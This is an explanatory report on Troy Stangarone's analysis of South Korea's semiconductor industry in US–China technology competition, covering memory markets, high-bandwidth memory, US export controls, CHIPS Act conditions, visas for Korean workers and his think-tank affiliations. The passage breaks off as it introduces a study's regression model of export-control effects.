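# Troy Stangarone on South Korea's Semiconductor Industry in US–China Technology Competition

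## Who Stangarone is and what South Korea's chipmakers produce

Troy Stangarone is an American analyst of South Korean trade and foreign policy. Since at least 2019, he has written about what the US–China rivalry means for South Korea's semiconductor industry, particularly its two large chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. Together they make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and data centers.

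In recent years Washington has tried to slow China's progress in advanced chips through export controls, which require a licence, often refused, to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. It has also subsidised companies that build chip factories in the United States. Both policies affect Samsung and SK Hynix, which use American machinery and both sell and manufacture chips in China. South Korea has a lot at stake, since chips made up 51.8 percent of its exports in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*.

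### Career and affiliations

Stangarone holds a bachelor's degree in political science and economics from the University of Memphis and a master's in international relations from the London School of Economics. Early in his career he worked in Congress for Senator Robert Torricelli and as an aide to Governor James McGreevey of New Jersey, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute that later employed him.

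He became known at the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI), a Washington think tank that deals only with Korea. He rose to Senior Director, worked mainly on trade, and ran the institute's relations with Congress. He interrupted that work for two fellowships. The Asan Institute's *Asan Symposium* dates the first, a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship that he spent in South Korea, to 2012–2013, and the second, a visiting fellowship at the East-West Center, to 2018–2019.

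Stangarone's registered connection with the Korea Economic Institute (KEI) ended on August 9, 2024, according to KEI's *Supplemental Statement* (2024), a filing with the US Department of Justice. He moved to the Wilson Center, where he helped lead the Indo-Pacific program as its deputy director and ran the institute's Korea center, which is named after its backers, Hyundai Motor and the Korea Foundation. The Wilson Center's *Troy Stangarone* now lists him as a former director but doesn't say when he left.

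He has since returned to the Korea Economic Institute (KEI) as a visiting senior fellow, according to its current biography of him. He is also a non-resident fellow at the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology. He writes columns for The Korea Times and articles for The Diplomat, and the Carnegie Mellon institute's *Troy Stangarone* also lists a column in the Korean daily The Hankook Ilbo.

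Stangarone therefore writes as a trade and alliance analyst, not as an engineer or AI safety researcher. His work is useful on exports, investment, American law and the politics of the alliance, but it does not explain how memory chips work or what risks AI systems pose.

### KEI's registration as a foreign agent

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law, requires people and organizations that do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Department of Justice and disclose what they do and who pays them. KEI has registered as an agent of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP), a public research institute in South Korea. KEI's president, Snyder, says in *Message from the President* that the South Korean government funds all of KEI's work through KIEP.

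KEI received $1,571,293 from KIEP in the six months to August 2024, the period in which Stangarone left. It received $1,361,925 in the six months to February 2026, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Supplemental Statement* (2026).

The word "agent" can mislead because the law's definitions are broad. A foreign principal can be any organization that a foreign government finances in major part. "Political activity" covers anything intended to influence US officials, or any section of the American public, on policy. Publishing papers and holding public events can qualify, and these are the activities KEI reported under that heading in 2024.

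Registration does not show that Korean officials dictated or approved what Stangarone wrote. Snyder says that KEI has an independent board, takes no positions on specific policies, and lets its experts express their own views. But the separation is not complete. In its 2024 filing, KEI said its president sets the institute's direction "guided by the KEI Board of Directors and the President of KIEP." The same filing lists Stangarone among the staff who had filed their own registration forms. Magazines have also disclosed the link. His Foreign Policy author page, for example, includes a notice of KEI's registration.

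Stangarone wrote his April 2023 brief for the US Congress, for example, while he was on KEI's staff. His salary came from an institute that Seoul funds, and Seoul had a direct interest in the outcome. This doesn't make his figures wrong, but it is a good reason to check them and to look for costs he may have passed over. He still had a link to Korean money after he moved to the Wilson Center, because Hyundai Motor and the Korea Foundation had supported the creation of the center he directed there.

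### Memory, foundries and fabs

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips. Some companies that design chips make them in their own fabs, while others pay a foundry, a business that makes chips designed by other companies.

Samsung and SK Hynix both design and make two main kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM is fast working memory that holds whatever a computer is using at the moment and loses its contents when the power is off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power, so phones and solid-state drives use it for storage.

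The Korean companies lead in both DRAM and NAND flash. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 38 percent of world DRAM revenue and SK Hynix 29 percent, while the American memory maker Micron had 21 percent and China's CXMT 9 percent. These are estimates by market analysts at Counterpoint Research, which 박 (2026) reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* for the Korean news site iNews24. The Korean companies' combined share was smaller in NAND flash, where Samsung had 28 percent of revenue and SK Hynix 19 percent in the same quarter, according to 권 (2026) in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위*.

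Only Samsung combines memory with a large foundry business, while SK Hynix is essentially a memory company. AMRO, a regional economic research organization, describes South Korea as comparatively weak in chip design and in logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Nvidia and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC dominate those areas. AMRO also warns that much of the memory market remains cyclical, with prices that rise steeply when supply is short and fall when it is not.

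Memory prices are very high in late 2026. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter was about $200 billion, 369 percent higher than a year before. The amount of memory shipped, measured in bits, grew by only about 4 percent in the quarter, and Counterpoint attributes the boom to price rather than volume. SK Hynix reported an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won ($62.8 billion) for the quarter, or 80 percent of its revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

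### How high-bandwidth memory works

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked vertically and placed beside an AI processor so that data reaches it quickly. In an ordinary computer the DRAM sits on separate chips some distance from the processor, and data travels between them through relatively narrow channels on the circuit board. HBM makers shorten the distance and add many more channels. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) describes the design, which comes together in roughly four steps:

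1. The manufacturer makes DRAM dies, which are single pieces of silicon circuitry. It uses the same production lines as for standard DRAM, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026), in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, point out, so more HBM means less ordinary memory.
2. It creates tiny vertical electrical connections through the dies, which engineers call through-silicon vias. This work and related tasks account for 10 of the 19 major steps in making an HBM chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025).
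3. It stacks the dies, twelve high in one recent Samsung product, on top of a base die. The base die contains logic circuits that manage the traffic between the stack and the processor.
4. A packaging plant mounts the finished stack right next to the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon whose wiring joins the two.

Samsung's foundry contributes to the third step by making the base die for HBM4, the sixth and current generation, on its own 4-nanometer process (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). The fourth step matters for policy because HBM remains a separate product until a packaging plant joins it to a processor. Governments can therefore restrict it separately, as the United States did for sales to China in December 2024.

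A memory stack's bandwidth is the number of its data connections times the rate at which each one carries bits. An HBM3E stack, from the generation before HBM4, has 1,024 connections, compared with 64 on a standard server memory module. Each HBM3E connection runs at up to 9.6 gigabits per second, which gives the stack a bandwidth of about 1.2 terabytes per second. HBM4 doubles the connections to 2,048. Samsung's version sustains 11.7 gigabits per second on each, so one stack delivers about 3 terabytes per second.

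AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, need this bandwidth because the models are so large. To produce each piece of output, an accelerator has to fetch a great many of the model's stored numbers from memory, and it can calculate much faster than ordinary DRAM can supply them. The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994. Without enough bandwidth, an expensive processor sits idle much of the time, and buying a faster one does not help. According to AI Frontiers, HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

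SK Hynix developed HBM with the American chip designer AMD and produced the first HBM chip in December 2013. The first product to use it, in 2015, was an AMD graphics processor mainly for video games. Nvidia adopted HBM for a data center processor the following year, and every major maker of AI chips now uses it, including Huawei in China.

Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares of revenue:

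| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| July–September 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| October–December 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| January–March 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| April–June 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

The two Korean companies thus held 83 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimate that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). They inferred these figures from export statistics for the provinces where each company produces or packages its HBM. Samsung told investors on October 29 that its HBM share appeared to have caught up with its share of DRAM as a whole, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"* (권, 2026). This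 is consistent with Bernstein's estimate but doesn't confirm that Samsung has overtaken SK Hynix.

Most of SK Hynix's and Samsung's DRAM revenue currently comes from products other than HBM, although HBM gets most of the attention. The research firm TrendForce put total DRAM revenue for the third quarter at $55.3 billion for SK Hynix and $72.8 billion for Samsung, according to 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Based on these totals and Bernstein's estimates, HBM brought in about a seventh of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue and about an eighth of Samsung's. Much of the rest came from ordinary server memory, which AI data centers also buy in bulk. The two companies also differ in how much they depend on Nvidia. *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was not among Samsung's five largest customers in the first half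 of 2026.

### Exposure to both the United States and China

South Korea's chip industry depends on the United States for equipment and customers, and the country, a treaty ally that hosts American troops, depends on it for security. All major memory makers use etching technology from the American company Lam Research, and Applied Materials, also American, is a major supplier of the machines that make through-silicon vias. North American cloud companies placed the extra orders for server memory that pushed up DRAM prices in the third quarter of 2026. China is both a market and a production base. In November 2026 South Korea exported $30.62 billion of goods of all kinds to China and $26.22 billion to the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix also own memory fabs in China that run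 partly on American machines, for which the two companies now need the US government's permission year by year. The US government can therefore stop a Korean company from upgrading a factory in China even when neither the South Korean nor the Chinese government objects.

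## 2019 to mid-2022: dependence on chip exports, the Huawei ban and technology cooperation

### The January 2019 warning

In *Is This the End of South Korea's Semi-Charmed Export Life?* (The Diplomat, January 2019), Stangarone argued that a boom in memory chips had rescued South Korean exports but also made the economy depend heavily on one product and one company.

South Korea's exports fell from a record $572.7 billion in 2014 to $495.4 billion in 2016, the first time in 58 years that they had dropped two years in a row, then recovered to $573.7 billion in 2017. Stangarone attributed the recovery to a semiconductor "super-cycle", a long period of strong demand and high prices, rather than to growth in the world economy. Memory chip exports rose from $31.6 billion in 2016 to $78.1 billion in the first eleven months of 2018. They accounted for more than 40 percent of export growth in 2017,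 while exports of cars, steel and ships stagnated or fell.

By his count, memory chips grew from 5 percent of South Korean exports in 2014 to 14 percent in 2018. Memory and processor chips together made up 17.7 percent of exports, compared with about 6.7 percent for cars. Samsung also came to rely more on chips, which earned 48.4 percent of its operating profit in 2015 and 77 percent in 2018.

Stangarone expected a hard year because demand for phones, computers and data centers was weak and China's economy was slowing during its trade dispute with the United States. He also saw a longer-term threat from Chinese chipmakers with state backing, such as Yangtze Memory, a NAND flash producer founded only in 2016. He suggested that "a bit more diversity would benefit both South Korea and Samsung." He mentioned Samsung's move into chips for cars, but did not otherwise say how to diversify or what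 it might cost.

### The memory price cycle

Memory prices swing because supply responds slowly to demand. A modern fab costs $15 billion to $25 billion, according to AMRO's *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), and takes years to build. When demand rises, manufacturers can't quickly make more chips, so prices jump. High profits then encourage several of them to expand at once. If the new capacity arrives when customers are using up their stocks instead of ordering, prices collapse. AMRO puts the falls in past downturns at 40 to 60 percent. Manufacturers have already paid for their fabs, so they tend to keep them running, which prolongs the glut. Eventually they cut investment, and they are short of capacity again when demand next rises.

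Stangarone was writing about a year into a downturn. DRAM prices had more than doubled in the year from June 2016 and peaked in January 2018, but had since fallen by more than 30 percent. Samsung and SK Hynix were already cutting capital spending to avoid a bigger glut.

The slump he feared came in 2019, when chip exports fell by 25.9 percent to $93.9 billion (The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Export Share Drops to 10% Range*). Total exports fell by 10.3 percent, the first double-digit drop in ten years (CGTN's *S. Korea exports see double-digit fall for 1st time in 10 years*, 2020). The trade ministry also blamed the US–China dispute, Brexit and Japan's restrictions on exports to South Korea. But chips had made up 20.9 percent of exports in 2018, so their decline alone cut total exports by about 5.4 percent, roughly half of the fall. The economy grew by only 2 percent, its slowest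 rate since 2009 (Free Malaysia Today's *S. Korea posts lowest growth in a decade for 2019*, 2020).

Chip exports soon rose again. In a February 2021 article, *The Impact of COVID-19 on South Korean Trade in 2020*, Stangarone reported that they had grown by 19.62 percent in the last quarter of 2020, when people working from home needed more computers.

### The warning after the AI boom

Chips now make up a far larger share of South Korea's exports than they did when Stangarone wrote. The shares for 2018 to early 2023 come from Daum's *Korea's share of global export drops to lowest since financial crisis*. The 2024 share is chip exports divided by total exports, using figures from KED Global's *Korea’s 2024 exports hit all-time high, driven by chips, shipments to China*. The 2025 share comes from AMRO, and the June 2026 share comes from Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea Wants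 the Full AI Stack. Canada Can Help*.

| Period | Chips as a share of South Korea's exports |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 20.9% |
| 2019 | 17.3% |
| 2022 | 18.9% |
| January–March 2023 | 13.6% |
| 2024 | 20.8% |
| 2025 | 24.4% |
| June 2026 | 43.8% |
| November 2026 | 51.8% |

The official share for 2018 is higher than Stangarone's 17.7 percent, probably because he counted only memory and processor chips. The last two rows cover single months in an exceptional year, so they are not strictly comparable with the annual figures.

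The boom can be read as refuting Stangarone. South Korea stayed concentrated in memory, and its annual exports passed $1 trillion for the first time in 2026. If Samsung and SK Hynix had moved money out of memory in 2019, they might have had less to sell when AI companies began buying it in bulk. HBM may also be harder to replace than the memory of 2018. Nvidia designs its AI processors around it, and CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* argues that a substitute would mean redesigning chips, software and data centers. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada adds that money alone won't get a rival into the market, because manufacturers learn to stack the chips reliably only by making successive generations of them. In July 2026 the Bank of Korea, the central bank, judged that supply was still short and that the boom would last for some time (The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle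 continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026)).

Exports excluding chips rose by 35 percent in the year to November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News, but this is weaker evidence of diversity than it seems. Computers account for more than a third of the increase, and 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*, attributes their growth to data centers' demand for solid-state drives, which are largely memory chips counted in a different customs category.

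The other reading is that the boom has made South Korea's dependence on chip exports riskier. The Bank of Korea found that four memory-related products supplied about 77 percent of the growth in the country's exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026 (The Korea Times, *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain*, 2026). Stangarone had worried about a figure of just over 40 percent. In 2019 he was watching phone sales and the Chinese economy, but the bank now lists spending cuts by big American technology companies among the main dangers. Economists interviewed in *Why South Korea's AI chip boom is a 'serious concern'* (Park, 2026) warned that construction, retail and small businesses would struggle to keep up.

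In the Bank of Korea's pessimistic scenario for a slowdown in American AI spending, chip exports in 2027 are $50 billion to $100 billion below its earlier forecast and economic growth is about 0.4 percentage points lower, according to a Reuters report carried by 凤凰网's *韩国央行紧急警告* (2026). The export shortfall is less than two months of chip exports at November's rate. But the bank assumed that chip prices would fall by only 10 percent, far less than in the downturns AMRO describes. If chip exports fell by 25.9 percent, as they did in 2019, while making up half of all exports, total exports would drop by about 13 percent even if other exports held steady.

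The second reading is stronger. Stangarone warned that an economy so reliant on memory would suffer when prices fell, as happened in 2019 and again in early 2023. He did not predict a permanent decline, so even a very large boom fits the cycle he described. His argument would fail if AI had ended that cycle, but it is too early to know whether it has. DRAM contract prices were still rising in November 2026, but the benchmark price for NAND flash fell from $30.6 to $28.2 in a month. The critics have a point about the remedy, because he never weighed what South Korea would have given up by diversifying.

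### Gains and losses from the Huawei ban

In June 2019 The Diplomat published Stangarone's second important article of the year, *How South Korea Could Win, and Lose, in Trump's Tech War*, which dealt with a new risk, American restrictions on Chinese technology companies. The US Commerce Department had put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on its Entity List effective May 16, 2019 (Skadden's *Commerce Department’s New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design* (2020)). Suppliers need a licence to send American goods or technology to a company on that list.

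Stangarone saw the clearest gains in phones. Huawei had aimed to overtake Samsung as the world's largest phone seller in 2020, but competing abroad would be difficult without Google's Android software and apps. He cited an estimate that Samsung could earn another $1.13 billion in operating profit if it took half of Huawei's market outside China, though he thought it unlikely to win that much. Samsung also hoped to supply 20 percent of the world's network equipment by 2020. Countries that shut out Huawei would need another supplier for their 5G mobile networks, but Nokia and Ericsson were also competing for those contracts.

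The losses would fall on Huawei's suppliers. Samsung sold Huawei screens, and SK Hynix sold it the DRAM for its flagship P30 phone. SK Hynix was more exposed because it had no phones of its own to sell in Huawei's place. Stangarone expected Washington to apply the ban to foreign companies whose parts contained licensed American technology. But Korean companies that complied could end up on the "unreliable entity list" that Beijing was drawing up to punish companies that cut off Chinese customers.

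Stangarone thought the ban would push China to replace foreign suppliers faster. Unless the United States could isolate China permanently, South Korea might eventually face Chinese competitors that no longer needed its chips.

The gains were small, at least at first. Korean companies' share of the world phone market rose from 23.1 percent in the third quarter of 2018 to 23.9 percent a year later (The Asia Business Daily's *Last Year Semiconductor Exports Down 25%*). In network equipment, Stangarone still called Samsung "a relatively small player" in January 2022.

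The losses came later than he expected. Huawei at first kept buying chips from South Korea and Taiwan. In 2020 Washington restricted those sales with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. Triolo (2024), writing for KEI, describes this as the first time US officials had used such far-reaching controls outside the United States. The first version, in May, targeted chips that Huawei had designed itself. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) widened the rule to cover standard products such as memory. Samsung and SK Hynix were then earning about 10 trillion won a year from selling memory to Huawei, according to KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix on toes as US tightens restrictions on Huawei* (2020). Washington used the same kind of rule in its broader controls on China's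 chip industry in October 2022.

China did pressure the Korean companies. Its main economic planning agency reportedly warned Samsung and SK Hynix in June 2019 not to block trade with Huawei, according to CSIS's *South Korea's Growing 5G Dilemma*. Stangarone's long-term concern has also held up fairly well, as AMRO reports that Huawei and the Chinese memory maker CXMT are developing HBM with government support. The Huawei ban doesn't fully explain this, since China's drive to make its own chips began earlier and later US controls gave it further reasons to continue.

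### Technology cooperation and the Texas fab

By 2022 Stangarone was writing less about South Korea's potential losses from US–China competition and more about how it could work with the United States. In *Why Tech Cooperation Will Reshape South Korea-U.S. Relations*, published in The Diplomat on January 28, 2022, he argued that technology would become a larger part of an alliance built around the threat from North Korea. He wrote that globalization had helped China catch up and weakened America's industrial base, especially in semiconductors, so Washington needed its allies' factories. Only Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC could make the most advanced chips. South Korea had its own reasons to cooperate, including a shrinking population that would leave its army short of soldiers and more reliant on technology.

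Stangarone proposed that South Korea and the United States choose partners separately for each technology rather than work only with each other. The patents behind 5G, for example, are spread across China, the United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan, so a bilateral effort on its successor would leave out important companies. China controlled many critical materials, so he also called for joint investment in alternative suppliers.

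Stangarone expected South Korea to resist any plan that "hollowed out" its chip industry to rebuild America's, and he thought the country was unlikely to take steps aimed directly at China. He also expected companies to follow their customers, whatever governments preferred.

The most concrete case was Samsung's plan for a second chipmaking site in Texas, in the town of Taylor, at a cost of at least $17 billion. President Biden's advisers Deese and Sullivan (2021), in *Statement by NEC Director Brian Deese and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, welcomed it as protection for American supply chains. Stangarone (2022) examined the plan in "Economic security and resiliency", a Korea Times column dated July 21, 2022. He said the fab would address three concerns within the alliance:

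- **Concentration in Asia.** More than 70 percent of the world's chip production was in Asia, exposed to Chinese pressure on Taiwan, economic coercion and water shortages.
- **Lost American capacity.** As production grew in Northeast Asia, the United States feared losing its own.
- **Rising demand.** Electric vehicles and AI would both need more chips.

But he doubted that Texas was the right place for a new fab. Power shortages during winter storms had closed Samsung's existing fab in Austin for more than a month in 2021, costing the company $369 million and deepening a global chip shortage. In July 2022, the state's grid operator was asking customers to use less electricity during a heat wave, and Austin was in a drought. Building nearby would let Samsung use the Austin fab's local suppliers but would expose the new fab to the same storms, heat and drought.

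Stangarone concluded that tax breaks had strongly influenced the decision. Samsung would get a 90 percent cut in property taxes for the first decade and 85 percent for the second, as part of a package worth a little under $1 billion. State and local authorities had also promised a steady power supply and water piped in from a neighboring county. He argued that governments should judge such projects by how well they could withstand a crisis, not just by whether the money went to an ally.

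The column is about the world relying too much on chips from Asia, whereas in 2019 Stangarone worried that South Korea itself relied too much on chips. A fab in Texas helps reduce the world's reliance on Asia but does little to reduce South Korea's reliance on chips, because South Korea does not export what Samsung makes in America. The fab has also been slow to help. AMRO described the Taylor fab as still under construction in March 2026, more than four years after Samsung announced it.

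## 2022 to 2023: export controls, subsidies and his advice to Congress

### The October 2022 controls

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department issued two rules restricting what China could buy to make advanced chips and supercomputers. The rules applied to all of China, whereas the Huawei ban had targeted one company. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022), officials said the aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, as National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had urged three weeks earlier.

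The controls covered advanced chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them and important components of those machines, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. They also restricted work at fabs in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers, DRAM at 18 nanometers, NAND flash with 128 layers, or anything more advanced. American engineers needed a licence even to service machines at these fabs.

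These limits applied to Korean-owned fabs because the rules depended on a fab's location and products, not its owner. Samsung made NAND flash in Xi'an, while SK Hynix made DRAM in Wuxi and owned a NAND fab in Dalian that Intel still operated. Triolo, a technology policy consultant, reports that the industry was surprised that the limits included memory, and that US officials seem to have realized late what this meant for the Korean companies. Over the following weekend, the officials wrote a private letter exempting foreign-owned fabs for one year. Industry officials told Triolo that suppliers had been minutes from withdrawing their staff.

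A year later the United States made the exemption indefinite. Lim (2023), in *How TSMC and other firms making the most advanced semiconductors are getting*, reported the decision and quoted a senior South Korean presidential aide as saying the chipmakers' most significant trade issues were now resolved. On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department gave the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix validated end-user (VEU) status, which lets a named factory receive controlled equipment without a licence for each shipment.

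VEU status did not cover extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The companies already could not install these machines in China. The status also remained subject to review, and Washington withdrew it in 2025.

### The April 2023 brief

Stangarone wrote for Congress about halfway through the one-year exemption, when nobody knew what would follow it. In *The Role of South Korea in the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain Strategy*, a brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, Stangarone (2023) argued that American policy could not succeed without allies. Washington needed foreign governments to enforce its export controls and foreign companies to build fabs in the United States.

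South Korea mattered most in memory chips, where Samsung and SK Hynix together held about 50 percent of the world market for NAND flash and nearly 70 percent for DRAM in 2022. South Korea also had 18 percent of the foundry market. In addition to Samsung's Texas fab, SK Hynix had promised $15 billion for a packaging plant and research center in the United States, and Samsung was considering spending another $200 billion on eleven American plants.

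But much of the two companies' production was in China. Stangarone wrote that Samsung made 40 percent of its NAND flash in Xi'an, while SK Hynix made half of its DRAM and at least 30 percent of its NAND flash at its Chinese plants. He warned that the companies might struggle to run these fabs once the exemption expired. Alper and Freifeld (2022), in *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix to be spared brunt of China chip crackdown*, reported slightly lower NAND flash figures from the consulting firm Yole Intelligence, 38 percent for Samsung and 25 percent for SK Hynix.

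Stangarone does not say in the brief how much of the world's memory came from these fabs, but it can be estimated from his figures by multiplying each company's share of the world market by the fraction of its output made in China. He gives only combined market shares, so the table divides them between the companies in proportion to their sales in the third quarter of 2026.

| Product and company | Estimated world share, 2022 | Part made in China | Share of world supply made there |
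|---|---|---|---|
| NAND flash, Samsung | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| NAND flash, SK Hynix | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| DRAM, SK Hynix | 30% | 50% | 15% |

A refusal to license equipment would therefore have affected fabs that made about 18 percent of the world's NAND flash and 15 percent of its DRAM. The NAND estimate stays between 15 and 20 percent however the 50 percent share is divided. The DRAM estimate could be as high as 17.5 percent if SK Hynix was nearly as large as Samsung.

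This supply would not have disappeared at once, because the fabs already had their machines. But they would have lost American maintenance and upgrades, and memory makers have to upgrade regularly to stay competitive. A shortage on this scale would have hurt buyers everywhere, including in the United States, so Washington would probably have hesitated to let the exemption lapse.

### Conditions on American subsidies

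The CHIPS Act of August 2022 offered $52 billion in grants and incentives for making chips in the United States. Its conditions bind only companies that accept the money, whereas export controls apply whether or not a company takes a subsidy. Stangarone listed three conditions that worried Seoul:

- **Business information.** Applicants had to disclose details of their management, expected profits and technology. Triolo adds that chipmakers sign confidentiality agreements with customers and had already objected to a US request for sensitive data in 2021.
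- **Profit sharing.** The government could claim part of a project's unexpectedly high profits. This is awkward for memory companies, because they need the profits of good years to cover losses in bad ones.
- **Expansion in China.** The guardrails limited subsidised companies' expansion there for ten years.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed guardrails in March 2023. Stangarone wrote that they had eased concerns about the Chinese fabs but that "broader issues persist." The final rule, issued that September, let companies expand the capacity of an advanced fab by up to 5 percent and an older type of fab by up to 10 percent. It also allowed routine equipment upgrades and dropped a proposed $100,000 limit on spending to expand in China. In *Korea's CHIPS Concerns are Mildly Assuaged*, Ramage lists that limit among the Korean companies' earlier worries. But a company that broke the final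 rule could have to repay its whole award.

The rule gave South Korean officials only part of what they wanted, since they had reportedly sought a 10 percent limit. It also made VEU status less valuable, because a company with permission to import machines for a Chinese fab could still risk its American subsidy by expanding that fab.

Stangarone asked Congress to examine whether such terms could discourage investment in the United States. The terms did not deter the two Korean companies, at least at first. Triolo reported in November 2023 that both were taking part in projects under the Act.

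### South Korea's own incentives

South Korea was also subsidising chipmaking at home. Its National Assembly had just passed what Stangarone called the K-CHIPS Act, which raised the tax credit for large companies' investment in facilities from 8 to 15 percent. The credit for smaller companies rose from 16 percent to up to 25 percent. According to the brief, tax breaks for research and development were 30 to 40 percent for large companies and up to 50 percent for small ones.

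The government also planned the world's largest chipmaking cluster outside Seoul. Samsung was to invest $228 billion there by 2042 and build five fabs.

Stangarone presented these measures as a way to protect an essential industry. Triolo saw a drawback, because the incentives would concentrate even more of the world's memory production near the border with North Korea. Stangarone had warned in 2022 about the concentration of chipmaking in Asia, but he did not apply that concern to the new cluster in his brief.

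### Visas for Korean workers

Stangarone's first recommendation was to pass the Partner with Korea Act. The bill would create up to 15,000 E-4 visas a year for South Koreans in "specialty occupations," which require specialized education or expertise. He argued that new fabs would be short of qualified workers and that Koreans could fill the gap while Americans trained for the jobs.

He wrote that the United States had agreed to such visas with its free trade agreement with South Korea. The bill's sponsors more cautiously describe the bill as building on that agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that South Korea has never received a dedicated visa quota, unlike Australia and Singapore.

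Congress had already let the proposal lapse at least once. A 2019 version had 53 cosponsors from both parties, but ProPublica's *Partner with Korea Act* (2019) lists no action after the bill went to a subcommittee. Representative Young Kim, a California Republican, and her colleagues reintroduced it in April 2023, the month of Stangarone's brief. According to Congress Docket's *Partner with Korea Act* (2023), that bill never got beyond referral to the House Judiciary Committee. Stangarone did not discuss why the bill kept stalling despite support in both parties.

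Kim introduced another version in July 2025. On September 4, US immigration agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Georgia. They detained 475 workers, including 317 South Koreans, according to Kang (2026), in *South Korea US visa*. Most of the Koreans worked for subcontractors, and most had B-1 visas, which are for temporary business visits. New chip fabs also need foreign specialists to install their equipment.

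The two governments dealt with the immediate problem without Congress. US officials confirmed that Korean companies could use B-1 visas for staff who install, service or repair equipment bought abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Confirms Rules on Korean Firms' Use of B-1 Visa*. In December 2025 the US Embassy in Seoul formally opened a desk to help companies with visas. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the desk had helped Samsung and SK, among others, during a trial period.

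The number of B-1 and B-2 visas issued to South Koreans then rose from an average of 1,212 a month in 2025 to 2,027 in January and February 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US issuance of nonimmigrant visas for Koreans falls by 8%* (2026). These figures include B-2 visas, which are for tourists, so they don't show how many more workers got in.

Congress had not passed the Partner with Korea Act by the end of November 2026. Son (2026), in *S. Korean Embassy to US woos Trump allies to expedite skilled visa*, reports that the South Korean embassy had been lobbying Republicans close to President Trump, but that a South Korean opposition lawmaker doubted this would bring quick results. Young Kim then lost her seat in the November election. Hwang (2026), in *All Four Korean Americans in the 120th Congress Will Sit in the*, points out that supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the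 Congress that meets in January 2027.

Stangarone identified the visa problem more than two years before the raid. But his remedy, the E-4 visa, might not have protected many of the people agents detained, because it is for specialty occupations and subcontractors' technicians may not qualify. Kang notes that the United States still has no separate visa for Korean technicians on short assignments. Nam (2026), in *Korea seeks dedicated US visa quota for shipbuilding workers*, reports that South Korea has also asked for a dedicated quota for shipyard workers. This request suggests that Seoul does not expect the E-4 to meet every need.

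### Investment in both countries

Stangarone also wanted a strategy that strengthened the chip industry in South Korea as well as the United States. He cited DuPont, an American chemical company. After Japan restricted exports to South Korea, DuPont invested in making photoresist, the light-sensitive material used to print circuits. He thought policymakers had paid too little attention to American investment of this kind.

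The largest commitment since then is South Korea's pledge to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding. American companies may also have invested more in South Korea, but a pledge of this size is far from the balance that Stangarone recommended.

### Oversight and the cost to Korean exports

Stangarone's third recommendation was that Congress hold hearings on American chip strategy and ask whether export controls were flexible enough to protect national security without damaging allies' businesses. It is unclear whether any hearing took up that question as he proposed. Triolo attributes the changes of 2023 to the Biden administration, whose officials met South Korean counterparts repeatedly between March and September.

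The most detailed test of the damage comes from Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*. They work at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade and used monthly South Korean export data from January 2018 to March 2024. The data divide goods into very narrow categories, which Kim and Cho matched to the products on American control lists. They then estimated how exports of those products to China and Hong Kong changed after the US tightened its controls in 2020, 2022 and 2023:

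log(exports) = β₁(after September 2020) + β₂(after October 2022) + β₃(after October 2023) + fixed effects

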